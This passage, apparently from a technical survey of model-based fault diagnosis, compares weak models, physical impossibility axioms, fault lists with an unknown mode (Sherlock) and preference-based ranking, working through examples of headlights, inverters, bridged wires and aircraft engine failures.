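A weak model lets a broken headlight shine without power, and GDE+ prevents this by listing every fault a headlight can have. Friedrich, Gottlob and Nejdl (1990), in *Physical Impossibility Instead of Fault Models*, proposed a way to prevent it without the list. The modeler adds statements of what no component can do in any mode, correct or faulty. Struss gives the example that headlights without voltage are never lit. For lamps in general, the sentence is:

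LAMP(x) ∧ lit(x) → voltage(x)

In words, if a lamp is lit, there is a voltage across it. I​t will be convenient to call this the lamp law.

Such a statement is a *physical impossibility axiom*. Despite the similar name, "physical negation", proposed by Struss and Dressler, is a different and stronger assumption. Under physical negation, a lit lamp must be working if the only listed fault is "broken". The lamp law doesn't lead to that conclusion because it doesn't come with a list of faults. Suppose a headlight has a corroded contact and glows dimly. GDE+ with only "broken" on its list would conclude that the headlight is working, while a program with the lamp law would conclude only that the headlight has voltage and would keep it as a possible fault.

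The lamp law does not contain the predicate AB, so a weak model with such laws added still satisfies the ignorance of abnormal behavior condition. All its minimal conflicts are positive, and its minimal diagnoses still determine all the others. However, the program, like GDE, can never prove that a component is normal.

### One law in the car

In the car whose headlights are lit while the starter and rear lights are dead, two of the four conflicts include the headlights:

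- {HLight, Wire5, Wire6, RLight}
- {HLight, Wire5, Wire6, Wire3, Wire4, Starter}

The headlights are in these conflicts only because GDE has to assume that they work before it can infer a voltage from their light. Under the lamp law, the light implies a voltage whether the headlights work or not. The assumption is no longer needed, so the headlights drop out of both conflicts. The 22 minimal diagnoses fall to 17:

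| Faulty components | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| The starter and the rear lights | 1 | 1 |
| One of battery, Wire1, Wire2, and one of headlights, Wire5, Wire6 | 9 | 6 |
| The starter, one of Wire3, Wire4, and one of headlights, Wire5, Wire6 | 6 | 4 |
| The rear lights, one of Wire3, Wire4, and one of battery, Wire1, Wire2 | 6 | 6 |

The five that disappear are the ones that include the headlights, such as the dead battery with broken headlights that shine anyway. The gain is modest, since 820 of all 1,024 assignments, minimal or not, are still diagnoses, compared with 886 before.

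Most of the remaining diagnoses are odd for a similar reason. One is that the battery and Wire5 are both faulty. With the battery dead, the voltage at the headlights would have to come from Wire5 itself. A modeler could exclude this with a law that any wire, working or broken, has a voltage at the end away from the battery only if it has one at the end nearer the battery.

With both laws, the program can reason back from the headlights to the starter. The headlights are lit, so they have a voltage. That voltage can only have come from the rear lights through Wire5 and Wire6, so the rear lights have a voltage too. By the same argument through Wire3 and Wire4, the starter also has one. The rear lights are dark and the starter does not turn, even though both have a voltage, so both are faulty. Neither conclusion depends on any other component working. The only minimal diagnosis left is {RLight,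 Starter}, which is what the driver thought.

GDE+ reached the same answer from its fault lists and also cleared the other eight components. The two laws clear none of those eight, because each may still be faulty in some way that has no effect in this case. That leaves 256 diagnoses.

### When the impossible happens

The lamp law is safer than the wire law. In the car where Wire1 is broken and the loose end of Wire5 touches a live conductor, the headlights have a voltage, so the lamp law holds, and the true diagnosis, {Wire1, Wire5}, is one of the 17. But the voltage at the headlight end of Wire5 did not come from its other end, which the wire law rules out. With that law, the program wrongly infers that the starter and rear lights must both be faulty.

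A voltmeter at the starter would show no voltage. With only the lamp law, the program would use this reading to narrow the 17 minimal diagnoses to 12. Six of those, including {Wire1, Wire5}, have just two faults. With the wire law as well, the reading contradicts the model whatever the program assumes about the components, even that all ten are faulty. De Kleer and colleagues point out that a diagnosis exists only if the system description and the observations are consistent, so here there is none. The repairer can at least conclude that a law is wrong, but not which one.

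A lamp cannot give off light without taking in energy, and no damage to the lamp can change that. The wire law rests on the weaker assumption that the wire touches nothing except its two terminals, which damage can make false, and worn insulation often does. The law therefore rules out something that is only unlikely, but the logic treats it as impossible. A modeler using impossibility axioms has to check whether each one would still hold if there were a connection that the wiring diagram doesn't show.

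### Finding the first diagnosis and the next

Friedrich and colleagues also argued that their axioms save computing time. Their results apply to models made of *Horn clauses*, which are rules with at most one conclusion, such as "if P and Q, then R" or "P and Q cannot both be true". The lamp law has this form. With impossibility axioms, a program can find a first diagnosis in polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of components. With fault models, the time can grow exponentially.

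*Computing Minimal Diagnoses with Critical Set Algorithms* (Mozetič, 1994) describes the simple procedure behind the fast result. The program assumes that every component is faulty and checks that this fits the observations. It then goes through the components one at a time and assumes each is normal. If the assumptions no longer fit the observations, it goes back to assuming that component is faulty.

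In the circuit of three multipliers and two adders, suppose the program considers the components in the order A1, A2, M1, M2, M3. It can mark A1, A2 and M1 as normal, which leaves {M2, M3}. It cannot also mark M2 or M3 as normal, because neither {M3} nor {M2} is a diagnosis. It therefore finds the minimal diagnosis {M2, M3} in six checks, while testing every assignment would take 32. If it had tried A1 last, it would have found {A1}. The first diagnosis is quick to find, but most repairers might set it aside.

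The procedure works only because adding faulty components to a diagnosis gives another diagnosis. If a component cannot be normal at one step, it cannot be normal later, when the program assumes fewer faults. Fault models break this property. With the two inverters that can only be stuck at 0 or shorted, the procedure would begin with both faulty, find a contradiction and stop, although a fault in either inverter alone is a diagnosis. A program with fault models also has many more combinations of modes to check.

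Mozetič (1992), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Model-Based Diagnosis*, credits Friedrich and colleagues with proving that deciding whether any diagnosis exists is NP-complete under a strong fault model. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one in polynomial time in every case.

They also proved a result that applies to weak models, with or without impossibility axioms. Given the minimal diagnoses found so far, deciding whether there is another one is NP-complete. Suppose the program has found all four minimal diagnoses of the multiplier circuit and looks for a fifth. The new one must not contain any of the four, so at least one component from each of them has to be normal. That settles A1 and M1, which are diagnoses by themselves. For {M2, M3} and {A2, M2}, the program can make M2 normal, or it can make both M3 and A2 normal:

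- If M2 is normal, only A2 and M3 can be faulty, and neither belongs to the conflict {A1, M1, M2}.
- If M3 and A2 are normal, only M2 can be faulty, and it does not belong to the conflict {A1, A2, M1, M3}.

So there is no fifth diagnosis. The program had two cases to check here, but a device with n components and k known diagnoses can have as many as nᵏ.

### How fast the programs ran

Mozetič's program IDA, the Incremental Diagnostic Algorithm, gets around this by stopping after a fixed number of diagnoses. With a weak model of a device with n components, and k minimal diagnoses already found, it finds the next one in time of order n²ᵏ. This is polynomial for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with every diagnosis. For 5,000 components and 14 known diagnoses, n²ᵏ has more than 100 digits.

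The measured times were nothing like that. Mozetič and Holzbaur (1993), in *Controlling the Complexity in Model-Based Diagnosis*, tested IDA on a long binary adder with five gates for each digit. Every input and output was 0 except the last sum, which was wrongly 1. They compared their times with those that de Kleer had published for his own programs on adders of this kind:

| Program | Gates | Result | Processor time |
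|---|---|---|---|
| GDE | 20 | diagnosed the adder | 60 seconds |
| Sherlock | 30 | diagnosed the adder | 60 seconds |
| De Kleer's 1991 program | 2,500 | five probable diagnoses | 6 seconds |
| IDA | 2,500 | first five diagnoses | 4 seconds |
| IDA | 5,000 | first 15 diagnoses | about a minute |

The 4- and 6-second times come from different computers, so the gap between them means little. The jump from tens of gates to thousands matters more, and both programs achieved it by looking for a few diagnoses instead of all. IDA did this with a strong model, in which each gate could be stuck at 0 or at 1, so the polynomial guarantee did not apply. The adder is an easy case in some ways, since it repeats the same five gates and has a single wrong output.

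In his 1994 paper, Mozetič tried to speed IDA up further but failed. He replaced the step that removes components one at a time with two methods that split the suspects into halves, which in theory need far fewer checks. For the first 60 diagnoses of the 5,000-gate adder, removing components one at a time took 552 failed checks, while the other two methods took 936 and 2,077. IDA usually finds a minimal diagnosis, or nearly one, immediately. It must then prove that no component can be removed, which takes one failed check per component, and splitting into halves only adds more checks.

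Mozetič got the same ranking with a model of the heart's electrical activity. The simple method found all the minimal diagnoses for 3,096 different electrocardiogram descriptions in 554 seconds, or under a fifth of a second each. Checking assignments against the model took 88% of that time. He concluded that researchers should make each check faster instead of reducing the number of checks, and that worst-case results are a poor guide to typical running times.

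Mozetič and Holzbaur suggest using fault models last, to limit the checks that take the most computation. In the multiplier circuit, the wiring alone shows that the wrong output F depends on A1, M1 and M2. A model of correct behavior then rules out M2 as the only fault. The program then tests only A1 and M1 against a list of faults. Suppose the only fault on the list is one binary digit of the output stuck at a fixed value. M1 would have produced 100 instead of 110, which fits. A1 would have produced 1010 instead of 1100, which does not fit because two digits differ. If the list is incomplete, this last step can still rule out the correct diagnosis.

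Other researchers tried to improve the search itself. In *Critical Reasoning*, Raiman et al. (1993) present IMPLODE, a program that represents conflicts and diagnoses more abstractly. They report the largest gains on the circuits that were hardest for earlier algorithms, including ones where a signal splits and its branches meet again.

### Raiman's alibi principle

Raiman had earlier found another way to restrict faulty components without listing their faults. His program TRIAL uses a two-way axiom, which counts a component as abnormal only if it misbehaves on the present inputs. He called the idea the *alibi principle*, because a working component can provide an alibi for others. In the multiplier circuit, the principle leaves 18 of the 32 assignments instead of 27. If a repairer establishes that A2 and M3 are working, M2 also counts as working, because G has the right value.

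The effect is larger with more measurements. De Kleer and Williams took five readings with M2 and A2 broken, and GDE still had eight diagnoses. The alibi principle rules out faults in A1, M1 and M3 because their outputs were all correct, which leaves {A2, M2} as the only diagnosis. The program reaches this diagnosis without a description of either fault.

Under the alibi principle alone, a dead battery with broken headlights remains a diagnosis for the car, because lamps that are lit without voltage are misbehaving and the program can treat them as abnormal. Adding the lamp law rules this diagnosis out. The headlights are lit, so they must have a voltage, and being lit with a voltage is correct behavior. The program can then conclude that they work without using a list of faults, but it needs both the law and the principle to do so.

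Mozetič and Holzbaur classify Raiman's principle as a special kind of strong fault model, and it causes the same problem for the fast procedure. For example, the two-way axiom makes the two inverters either both normal or both abnormal. The procedure starts with both abnormal and tries making each normal in turn. It finds a contradiction both times, so it reports that both inverters are faulty, even though the circuit may have no fault.

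An alibi also holds for only one set of inputs. The program would clear the inverter stuck at 1 in a test with an input of 0, because 1 is then the correct output. A part cleared in one test therefore has to become a suspect again in the next, or the repairer could put a broken part back into service.

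## The case for listing known faults and keeping an unknown mode

GDE+ can go wrong when the real fault is missing from its list. GDE has no list, so it treats a headlight that shines without power as seriously as one that has burned out. In 1989 de Kleer and Williams extended GDE into a program called Sherlock to avoid both problems. Sherlock's list for each component contains the known faults and an *unknown mode* for whatever the modeler did not think of. Each entry has a probability, so the program can treat an unforeseen fault as possible but unlikely.

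### Modes and their probabilities

In Sherlock, an inverter has four behavioral modes: good, stuck at 1, stuck at 0 and unknown. The model describes how the inverter behaves in each of the first three modes but not in the unknown mode, so no reading can contradict the unknown mode.

A component is in exactly one mode, so the probabilities of its modes add up to 1. A faulty component must also stay in the same mode through every test. A fault that changes between tests, such as a loose contact that comes and goes, belongs under the unknown mode.

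A *candidate* assigns a mode to every component. Sherlock assumes that components fail independently, which de Kleer and Williams admit is sometimes unfounded, so a candidate's prior probability is the product of the probabilities of its modes. After each reading, the program multiplies the probability of every candidate by one of three factors:

- 1, if the candidate predicted the reading
- 0, if the candidate contradicts the reading
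- 1/m, if it does neither, where m is the number of values the reading could have had

It then rescales the results to add up to 1. In a digital circuit m is 2, so each reading that a candidate fails to predict halves its weight relative to candidates that do predict it.

### Three inverters in a row

De Kleer and Williams demonstrate this on three inverters, A, B and C, connected in a row. X is the point between A and B, and Y is the point between B and C. A and B usually fail by sticking at 1, but C has a different design and usually fails by sticking at 0.

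| Mode | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Stuck at 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Stuck at 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Unknown | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Each of the three inverters has four modes, so there are 64 candidates. Before anyone measures the output, the candidate in which all three are good has a probability of 0.97.

The input is 0, so the output should be 1, but it is 0. This contradicts 22 candidates, including the one in which everything works. Of the 42 that survive, 21 predicted the 0. The other 21 predicted nothing, because they contain an unknown fault that leaves the output open. These six are the most probable:

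| Faulty inverter | Prior probability | Factor | Probability after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| B stuck at 1 | 0.00784 | 1 | 0.43 |
| C stuck at 0 | 0.00784 | 1 | 0.43 |
| A stuck at 0 | 0.00098 | 1 | 0.05 |
| A unknown | 0.00098 | 1/2 | 0.027 |
| B unknown | 0.00098 | 1/2 | 0.027 |
| C unknown | 0.00098 | 1/2 | 0.027 |

"A stuck at 0" and "A unknown" start with the same probability, but "A unknown" ends up half as probable as "A stuck at 0" because it did not predict the reading. A's most common fault, sticking at 1, is not in the table because it would not explain the wrong output, since A should output 1 anyway when its input is 0.

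These six candidates account for 98.6% of the probability, and the other 36 account for the rest. In *Model-based Monitoring*, a lecture that uses the same circuit, Williams (2006) makes the general point that an unknown mode produces an exponential number of diagnoses, but that they have little of the probability.

Sherlock next recommends measuring Y because it chooses the measurement with the lowest expected remaining uncertainty. Y is 1 if B is stuck at 1, and 0 if C is stuck at 0 and the others work.

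A repairer could also run a second test with an input of 1. If the output is 0, as it should be, the reading eliminates none of the six candidates, since all three stuck-at candidates in the table predict it. But it halves the weight of the unknown faults again, and each falls to 0.014, while the two leading candidates rise to about 0.44 each.

### A fault that no listed mode explains

Now suppose the second test gives the opposite result, so that an input of 1 produces an output of 1. De Kleer and Williams don't work through this case, so the numbers here are a new calculation using their rules.

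The chain of three inverters now passes its input on unchanged. A short circuit from input to output in one inverter would cause this, but that fault isn't on the list. If all three inverters were good, the output would be the opposite of the input. If any were stuck, its output would be the same in both tests, and so would the final output. The final output changed from 0 to 1, so the two readings rule out all 27 candidates that use only listed modes.

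That leaves 21 candidates, all with an unknown fault. None of them predicted either reading, so each keeps a quarter of its prior weight. The three candidates with a single unknown fault, in A, B or C, each have a probability of 0.33. Without the unknown mode, no diagnosis would remain. According to de Kleer and Williams, earlier programs that met an unforeseen fault either started making useless measurements or gave up.

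Sherlock can then locate the fault. Suppose B is the shorted inverter, and the repairer measures 0 at Y while the input is 1. This rules out the candidate in which only C is faulty, because working inverters A and B would have produced a 1 at Y. The probabilities of the other two candidates each rise to about a half. Next, the repairer measures 0 at X. This rules out the candidate in which only A is faulty, because a working B would have turned that 0 into a 1 at Y. The candidate in which only B has an unknown fault now has a probability above 0.99, so Sherlock has found the inverter to replace without having a description of a short circuit.

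### Why nothing can be proved healthy

As Struss pointed out, a program with an unknown mode on every list can never exonerate a component.

In de Kleer and colleagues' 1990 paper, Sherlock's sentence for an abnormal inverter is:

INVERTER(x) ∧ AB(x) → S1(x) ∨ S0(x) ∨ U(x)

U(x) means that x is in its unknown mode. The sentence violates the ignorance of abnormal behavior condition because it describes abnormal inverters. But it restricts nothing, since U(x) is always available. The paper therefore defines a weaker condition, *limited knowledge of abnormal behavior*, which Sherlock does satisfy.

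Suppose the system description and observations are consistent with component c being abnormal, and also with some assignment of normal or abnormal to other components. The condition requires that the description and observations are also consistent with both together. In other words, if c can be abnormal at all, it can be abnormal alongside any possible assignment to the other components.

This is enough for diagnoses to grow as they do under a weak model. If c is normal in a diagnosis, we can drop the claim about c, and what remains is still consistent. By the condition, we can then add that c is abnormal, and the result is a diagnosis. We can repeat this step to add as many abnormal components as we like, as long as each can be abnormal by itself.

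The pair of inverters whose only listed faults are stuck at 0 and shorted fails the condition, because either inverter can be faulty but not both. Adding an unknown mode to each inverter's list makes it possible again for both to be faulty.

Sherlock therefore allows exactly the same sets of faulty components as a model of correct behavior alone. In the row of three inverters, an output of 0 for an input of 0 is compatible with a fault in any one, any two or all three, even if the modeler lists stuck-output faults. All of Sherlock's extra precision must come from the probabilities.

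### Precision from probabilities

The probabilities can nearly rule out a fault in a component. Suppose inverter A, tested by itself, correctly turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. These readings contradict both stuck-at modes. If the list contained only those two faults, GDE+ would conclude that A works. Sherlock keeps the unknown mode, but its weight halves with each reading, from 0.001 to 0.00025. The probability that A is faulty drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,000. Most of the drop comes from contradicting the common fault, so listing known faults helps even a repairer who doesn't care how a part failed.

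The car with lit headlights but a dead starter and dead rear lights is a harder test, because an unknown mode brings back all 22 minimal diagnoses. Suppose each part is good with probability 0.99, has its listed fault with probability 0.009 and has an unknown fault with probability 0.001. The driver's diagnosis, a broken starter and broken rear lights, needs two listed faults, which gives 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. A dead battery with headlights that shine anyway needs one listed fault and one unknown fault. Headlights with an unknown fault are as likely to be dark as lit, so this diagnosis gets 0.009 × 0.001 × 1/2 = 0.0000045. The driver's diagnosis is therefore 18 times as probable.

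This preference is clear, but less decisive than it looks. The nine diagnoses of this odd kind combine a fault in the battery or its first two wires with an unknown fault in the headlights or their wires. Together they have half the weight of the driver's diagnosis. With these numbers the driver is right about two times out of three, whereas GDE+ would have reported the same diagnosis as certain.

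### Precision from preferences

Dressler and Struss rank modes without numbers, using a method Struss describes in his 2008 chapter. The modeler orders each component's modes by preference, with "ok" at the top and the unknown mode at the bottom, but need not rank every pair of faults in between. One diagnosis is better than another if it gives every component the same mode or a preferred one, and gives at least one component a preferred mode. A *preferred diagnosis* is one for which no other diagnosis is better.

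The method expresses this ordering through default rules, which are assumptions that its program, the Default-based Diagnosis Engine (DDE), makes unless something contradicts them. Each rule lets DDE assume a mode only after it has refuted all the modes ranked above it. DDE therefore considers an unknown fault only when no listed fault fits.

For the three inverters, this leaves three preferred diagnoses after the first test: B stuck at 1, C stuck at 0 and A stuck at 0. "A unknown" is also a diagnosis, but "A stuck at 0" is preferred to it. If the second test gives an output of 1, the three preferred diagnoses are a single unknown fault in A, in B or in C, the same three that Sherlock ranks highest.

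DDE needs no estimates of how often parts fail, but its results are less informative. Its preferences apply only within one component, so it cannot rank a fault in A against a fault in C. After the first test, Sherlock calculates that C stuck at 0 is eight times as probable as A stuck at 0. It also assigns a total probability of 8% to the single unknown faults at that stage, whereas DDE ignores them until a reading contradicts the listed faults. DDE cannot exonerate components either, because the unknown mode remains possible.

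An unknown mode can still carry some information about the fault. *Practical Model-Based Diagnosis with Qualitative Possibilistic Uncertainty* (2013) describes a method that accepts an abnormal output as a diagnosis. If a filter's output is noisy and no listed fault predicts noise, the program can report "noisy output" as a new fault of the filter. Listed faults may take priority over such entries. An expert can then decide whether the description matches a real way for the filter to fail, or a repairer may find it enough to act on.

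### Searching through the candidates

If each of n components has k modes, there are kⁿ candidates, or 2ⁿ with the two modes used in GDE. De Kleer and Williams tested Sherlock on circuits of up to 400 gates with four modes per gate. The largest circuits had roughly 10²⁴⁰ candidates, compared with 10¹²⁰ if each gate could only be normal or abnormal. *Probabilistic Model-based Diagnosis* (Williams, 2010) presents this as a trade-off, because fault models make more predictions and so are easier to rule out, but they also increase the number of candidates.

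With an unknown mode, finding some diagnosis is trivial, although deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for strong fault models in general. The candidate in which every component has an unknown fault fits any observations, unless the observations alone contradict the system description. That candidate is useless to a repairer, so Sherlock looks for the most probable candidates instead.

Sherlock finds the leading diagnoses by taking candidates in order of prior probability. Before rescaling, a reading can only lower a candidate's weight or leave it unchanged, so the weight can't exceed the prior. Once the next candidate's prior is below the weights of those already found, no later candidate can overtake them. Sherlock usually stops when it has five leading diagnoses, or when those it has found account for three quarters of the total probability. It also ignores candidates less than a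 hundredth as probable as the best one.

In the three-inverter example, the search starts with the candidate in which all three inverters are good, which the output contradicts. The next three candidates are equally probable, and each has one inverter in its most common failure mode. The output contradicts "A stuck at 1" but fits the other two. Those two account for 85% of the probability, so the search can end after checking only a few of the 64 candidates.

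### Where the probabilities come from

All of this depends on failure probabilities, which are almost never directly available, as Srinivas (2013) points out in *Modeling Failure Priors and Persistence in Model-Based Diagnosis*. One reason is that a probability of failure means little without a period of time. A part with a 5% chance of failing within a day is much worse than one with a 5% chance of failing within a week.

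Srinivas calculates the prior from the mean time between failures, a figure that manufacturers often publish. If a part is equally likely to fail at any moment, the probability that it has failed after t hours is

1 − e^(−t/MTBF)

where MTBF is the mean time between failures in hours. One example is a circuit with three gates, in which the and-gate has an MTBF of 100 hours and the or-gate 250. All the readings look correct. If the circuit has run for 10 hours, the probability that everything works is 0.996, and the cheapest choice is to do nothing. If it has run for 90 hours, this falls to 0.61. There is a 0.39 chance that the and-gate and the or-gate are both stuck at 0 in a way that happens not to show, and now it is cheaper to replace both. The readings are the same in the two cases, and only the priors have changed.

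*A framework for continuously estimating persistent and intermittent failure probabilities* (de Kleer, Do and colleagues, 2008) mentions two usual sources of priors, the manufacturer and fleet-wide service records. Both are much better suited to listed faults than to the unknown mode. A manufacturer's mean time between failures (MTBF) combines failures of every kind. Service records could show how many past failures fitted no listed fault, if someone investigated each one, but a new design has no such records. The 0.001 in the inverter example is a small number chosen for illustration.

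### When the unknown mode has the wrong probability

The effect of a wrong value depends on whether a listed fault still fits the readings. After the first test on the three inverters, several do, and the answer then depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior of each unknown mode | Combined probability of the three single unknown faults |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9% |
| 0.001 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 46% |

At the top of the table, Sherlock gives almost no weight to an unforeseen fault that resembles a listed one. At the bottom, the fault models are much less useful, and Sherlock behaves more like GDE.

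After the second test, when the readings contradict all the listed modes, the size of the unknown modes' shared prior no longer matters. The three unknown faults come out about equally probable whether it is 0.0001 or 0.01. The result now depends on how the unknown modes' priors compare with one another. If C's were ten times as large as A's and B's, C would get a probability of about 0.83 instead of 0.33. Giving every part the same prior is a guess that all of them are equally prone to unanticipated faults.

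A small prior for the unknown mode can do more harm in a larger device, where two listed faults may together produce the same readings as one unforeseen fault. Two common faults at 0.008 each have a joint probability of 0.000064. A single unknown fault starts higher, at 0.001, but its weight halves with each reading it fails to predict. After four such readings it is at 0.0000625, just below the pair. If the pair predicted all four, Sherlock would rank the pair first, and the repairer could end up checking two working parts. If the unknown mode had started at 0.00001, the pair would have been ahead from the start.

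The factor of one half is itself a guess. It assumes that every possible value is equally likely, which De Kleer and Williams call "sometimes invalid". The assumption poorly describes an intermittent fault, which Sherlock has to treat as the unknown mode. An inverter that fails once in a thousand operations will give ten correct outputs in a row 99% of the time, so ten correct outputs are almost no evidence against the fault. But Sherlock would divide the weight of the unknown mode by 1,024 after seeing them.

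## Which unforeseen faults each approach catches, misplaces or misses

A fault is unforeseen if it matches none of the faults that the modeler listed. What a diagnosis program does with it depends on the readings:

- They may contradict correct behavior and every combination of listed faults.
- They may contradict correct behavior but mimic a listed fault, or a combination of listed faults.
- They may all look normal.

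If an inverter's only listed faults are "stuck at 0" and "stuck at 1", an unforeseen fault in it can be caught, mistaken for a listed fault, or missed. An inverter that is shorted and copies its input looks "stuck at 0" when the input is 0, but adding a second test with an input of 1 rules out both listed faults. An inverter that has only become slow passes both tests if the repairer waits long enough before reading the output.

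The table compares the four approaches, assuming that the fault lies in one of the model's components.

| Model | Readings contradict every listed fault | Readings mimic a listed fault | Readings all look normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct behavior only (GDE) | Detects the fault and narrows down its location | Does the same, since it has no list | Reports nothing and clears no component |
| Correct behavior and impossibility axioms | As GDE, with fewer suspects; if the fault breaks an axiom, may blame the wrong component or return no diagnosis | Does the same, since it has no list | Reports nothing and clears no component |
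| Fault list assumed complete (GDE+) | Returns no diagnosis | Blames a listed fault, in the right component or a wrong one | Reports nothing and may clear the broken component |
| Fault list with an unknown mode (Sherlock) | Detects the fault, narrows down its location and labels it unknown | Ranks the listed fault first and keeps the unknown one as less probable | Reports nothing and clears no component |

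When the repair is to replace a component, a diagnosis can name the wrong fault and still be useful if it names the right component. If GDE+ reports that the shorted inverter is stuck at 0, replacing the inverter still fixes the device. If the readings fit a listed fault in some other component, as they did with the car's shorted wire, the repairer replaces good parts.

GDE+ can also reach a wrong conclusion when every reading looks normal. The slow inverter passes both tests, which rules out both listed faults, so GDE+ concludes that the inverter works. When the device later fails at full speed, GDE+ will look for the fault only in the other components. The other three approaches do not rule out the inverter.

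### What all four approaches take for granted

Hamscher and Davis point out that a set of suspects can be complete only with respect to the model, not the real device. For example, a circuit board can fail because a metal track has cracked. If the model contains the chips but not the tracks, no program using that model can propose the crack. Giving each component an unknown mode does not help, because the track is not a component in the model.

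Struss lists the assumptions that set these limits. The model must have a fixed set of components, which suits a circuit but not a chemical plant or an ecosystem. The connections between components must be known and stay the same. The design must also be sound, so that the device works whenever its components do. Even careful designs can fail this condition, because in some circuits every part can be within tolerance while the whole misbehaves. This rarely happens, since the parts seldom deviate in just the wrong combination.

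Struss adds the assumption that every malfunction comes from a fault in a known component. In practice, the cause is often an object or substance that has got in from outside, or a change in the connections. Together, these assumptions limit even a weak fault model, which cannot represent a fault between components.

### Two wires that touch

A bridge fault is an unwanted connection between two wires, caused for example by a splash of solder. Every component still works, but the wiring no longer matches the diagram. In *Modeling when connections are the problem* (2006), de Kleer proposed a way to model such faults. One of his examples is a test circuit with six nand gates, each of which outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. Each gate has the same number as its output wire. Gate 16 receives wires 2 and 11, and gate 22 receives wires 10 and 16.

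In one test, wire 2 carries 0, so gate 16 should output 1. Wire 10 should also carry 1, so gate 22 should output 0, but it outputs 1. If the model describes only how correct gates behave, the most likely suspects are gates 10, 16 and 22.

Suppose the real cause is a bridge between wire 16 and wire 7, an input that carries 0 in this test. De Kleer includes this pair among the possible causes but does not follow it further, so the calculation here is new. In his model, joined wires carry 0 when two gates drive them to different values, so the repairer measures 0 on wire 16. With a 0 on wire 2, a working gate 16 would output 1, so GDE concludes with certainty that gate 16 is faulty, although nothing is wrong with it. GDE+ and Sherlock, if they list the usual stuck-at faults, report that the gate is stuck at 0.

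The repairer then changes wire 7 to 1 and no other input. The bridge now joins two wires that both carry 1, so wire 16 returns to 1, although the inputs of gate 16 have not changed. This contradicts "stuck at 0", and GDE+ has no diagnosis left. Sherlock assigns gate 16 an unknown fault. The repairer replaces the gate, but the fault remains. Hamscher and Davis warn of this pattern, in which a bridge looks like a wire that is grounded only some of the time, or like several faults at once.

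One remedy would be to add a component for the gap between every two wires, with "conducts" as its fault. Hamscher and Davis call this counterintuitive, and the number of gaps grows with the square of the number of wires. Davis's program instead starts with a model of gates and wires. If only several simultaneous faults would explain the readings, the program switches to a model of the board's physical layout and looks for bridges between neighboring wires. In the example above, it would not switch after the first test, because a fault in gate 16 alone explains that test.

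De Kleer makes each wire a component with three modes: good, shorted and unknown. This adds only one component per wire, so the model grows much more slowly. When a candidate contains two or more shorted wires, the program joins them and calculates the value they share. It represents each gate's pull on a wire separately from the wire's final value. A gate may pull a wire toward 0, toward 1 or have almost no effect. One pull toward 0 is enough to make the wire 0, unless the wire has a direct short to the power supply.

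The same change lets the program consider a broken gate that grounds its own input. Gate 23 also receives wire 16, so it becomes a fourth suspect.

Only nine of the circuit's 55 pairs of wires would explain the wrong output. (De Kleer gives the total as 66, which seems to count each wire paired with itself.) The 0 on wire 16 leaves four of these, and the second test leaves only the pair 7 and 16. In the largest circuit de Kleer tried, with 442 wires, 4,959 of the 97,461 pairs would explain a typical wrong output. His program needs less than a minute to find most structural faults in circuits of that size.

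This repair has its own limits. The program assumes that the circuit has no memory or feedback loops, that faults do not come and go, and that one fault does not cause another. It also rejects some bridges that could occur. If wires 3 and 11 touched, the circuit would probably oscillate, and the program drops this pair because it cannot find a steady value for the two wires. Adding bridges still leaves out interactions without contact, which Hamscher and Davis mention. Signals on neighboring wires can interfere with each other, and the gates on a chip can together draw enough current to disturb the power supply.

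### Eight engine failures

*Robust Operative Diagnosis as Problem Solving in a Hypothesis Space* (1988) describes Draphys, a program that diagnoses faults in an aircraft's engines and hydraulics during flight. Kathy Abbott of NASA tested it on real failures, including some missing from its list of known faults. The program's first stage matches symptoms against rules for known faults, drawn from pilots, engine designers and past cases.

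The second stage of Draphys has no descriptions of faults. It assumes that each suspect component in turn is abnormal and follows the effects along the connections between components to see whether they would account for all the abnormal sensors. Like a weak fault model, it identifies the faulty component but not what is wrong with it, although Draphys reasons only about "normal" and "abnormal", not exact values.

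Knowing which component has failed, but not how, can be enough to act on. A pilot who knows only that the compressor has failed would shut the engine down, but might just reduce the throttle if they knew that a compressor blade had eroded.

Abbott used eight official accident and incident reports on single engine failures. Four of them guided the design of Draphys, and she set the other four aside for testing. A colleague who did not know how the diagnosis worked reconstructed the symptoms from the reports. Abbott (1991), in *Robust Fault Diagnosis of Physical Systems in Operation*, gives the results case by case:

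| What happened | Rules for known faults | Reasoning about components |
|---|---|---|
| A turbine blade broke | Turbine blade separation, or flameout | Fan, compressor, combustor or turbine |
| The fan disintegrated | Turbine blade separation | Fan |
| A fan blade failed | Turbine blade separation | Fan |
| The engine swallowed many sea gulls | No diagnosis | Fan, compressor, combustor or turbine |
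| Both engines took in massive amounts of water | Flameout, or turbine blade separation | Combustor or turbine |
| The engine tore off the wing | Fuel system failure, or flameout | Fan |
| The turbine disk separated | Turbine blade separation | Combustor or turbine |
| A bearing failed | Flameout, or turbine blade separation | Compressor |

Abbott counts a diagnosis as successful if the program's answers include the correct one. By that standard, the rules succeeded in two cases, the broken blade and the separated disk, and the reasoning about components succeeded in seven.

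The rules had no entry for a broken fan, so they matched the two fan failures to the loss of a turbine blade, which has some of the same symptoms. They produced that diagnosis in six of the eight cases, and it was wrong in four. The errors came partly from missing entries and partly from applying a rule whenever its own symptoms were present, even if it left other symptoms unexplained. Abbott thinks a stricter test would have prevented some of these errors.

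The sea gulls' effects on the engine contradicted every rule, although "foreign object ingestion" was on the list. The rule for that fault described an engine that takes in something small and keeps running, but the gulls destroyed this engine almost at once. A fault can therefore be unforeseen even when its name is on the list.

Both stages missed the water because it came from outside the engine, and Draphys looks only for broken components. Abbott suggests treating the engine's inputs as possible sources of a fault. When the fan disintegrated, fragments also reached the engine on the opposite wing. The model had no path between the two engines, so Draphys would have treated damage there as a separate fault. Abbott left such paths out deliberately, because including every possible one would produce too many hypotheses.

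Seven out of eight is a generous score, because in two of the seven cases Draphys named all four main parts of the engine as suspects. Half the cases were also used to design the program, and Abbott does not report the other half separately. However, the accident reports contained no sensor recordings, so several sensors seemed to go wrong at the same moment. Draphys relies on the order in which sensors become abnormal, so recordings might have helped it narrow down the suspects.

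### Deriving faults from physics

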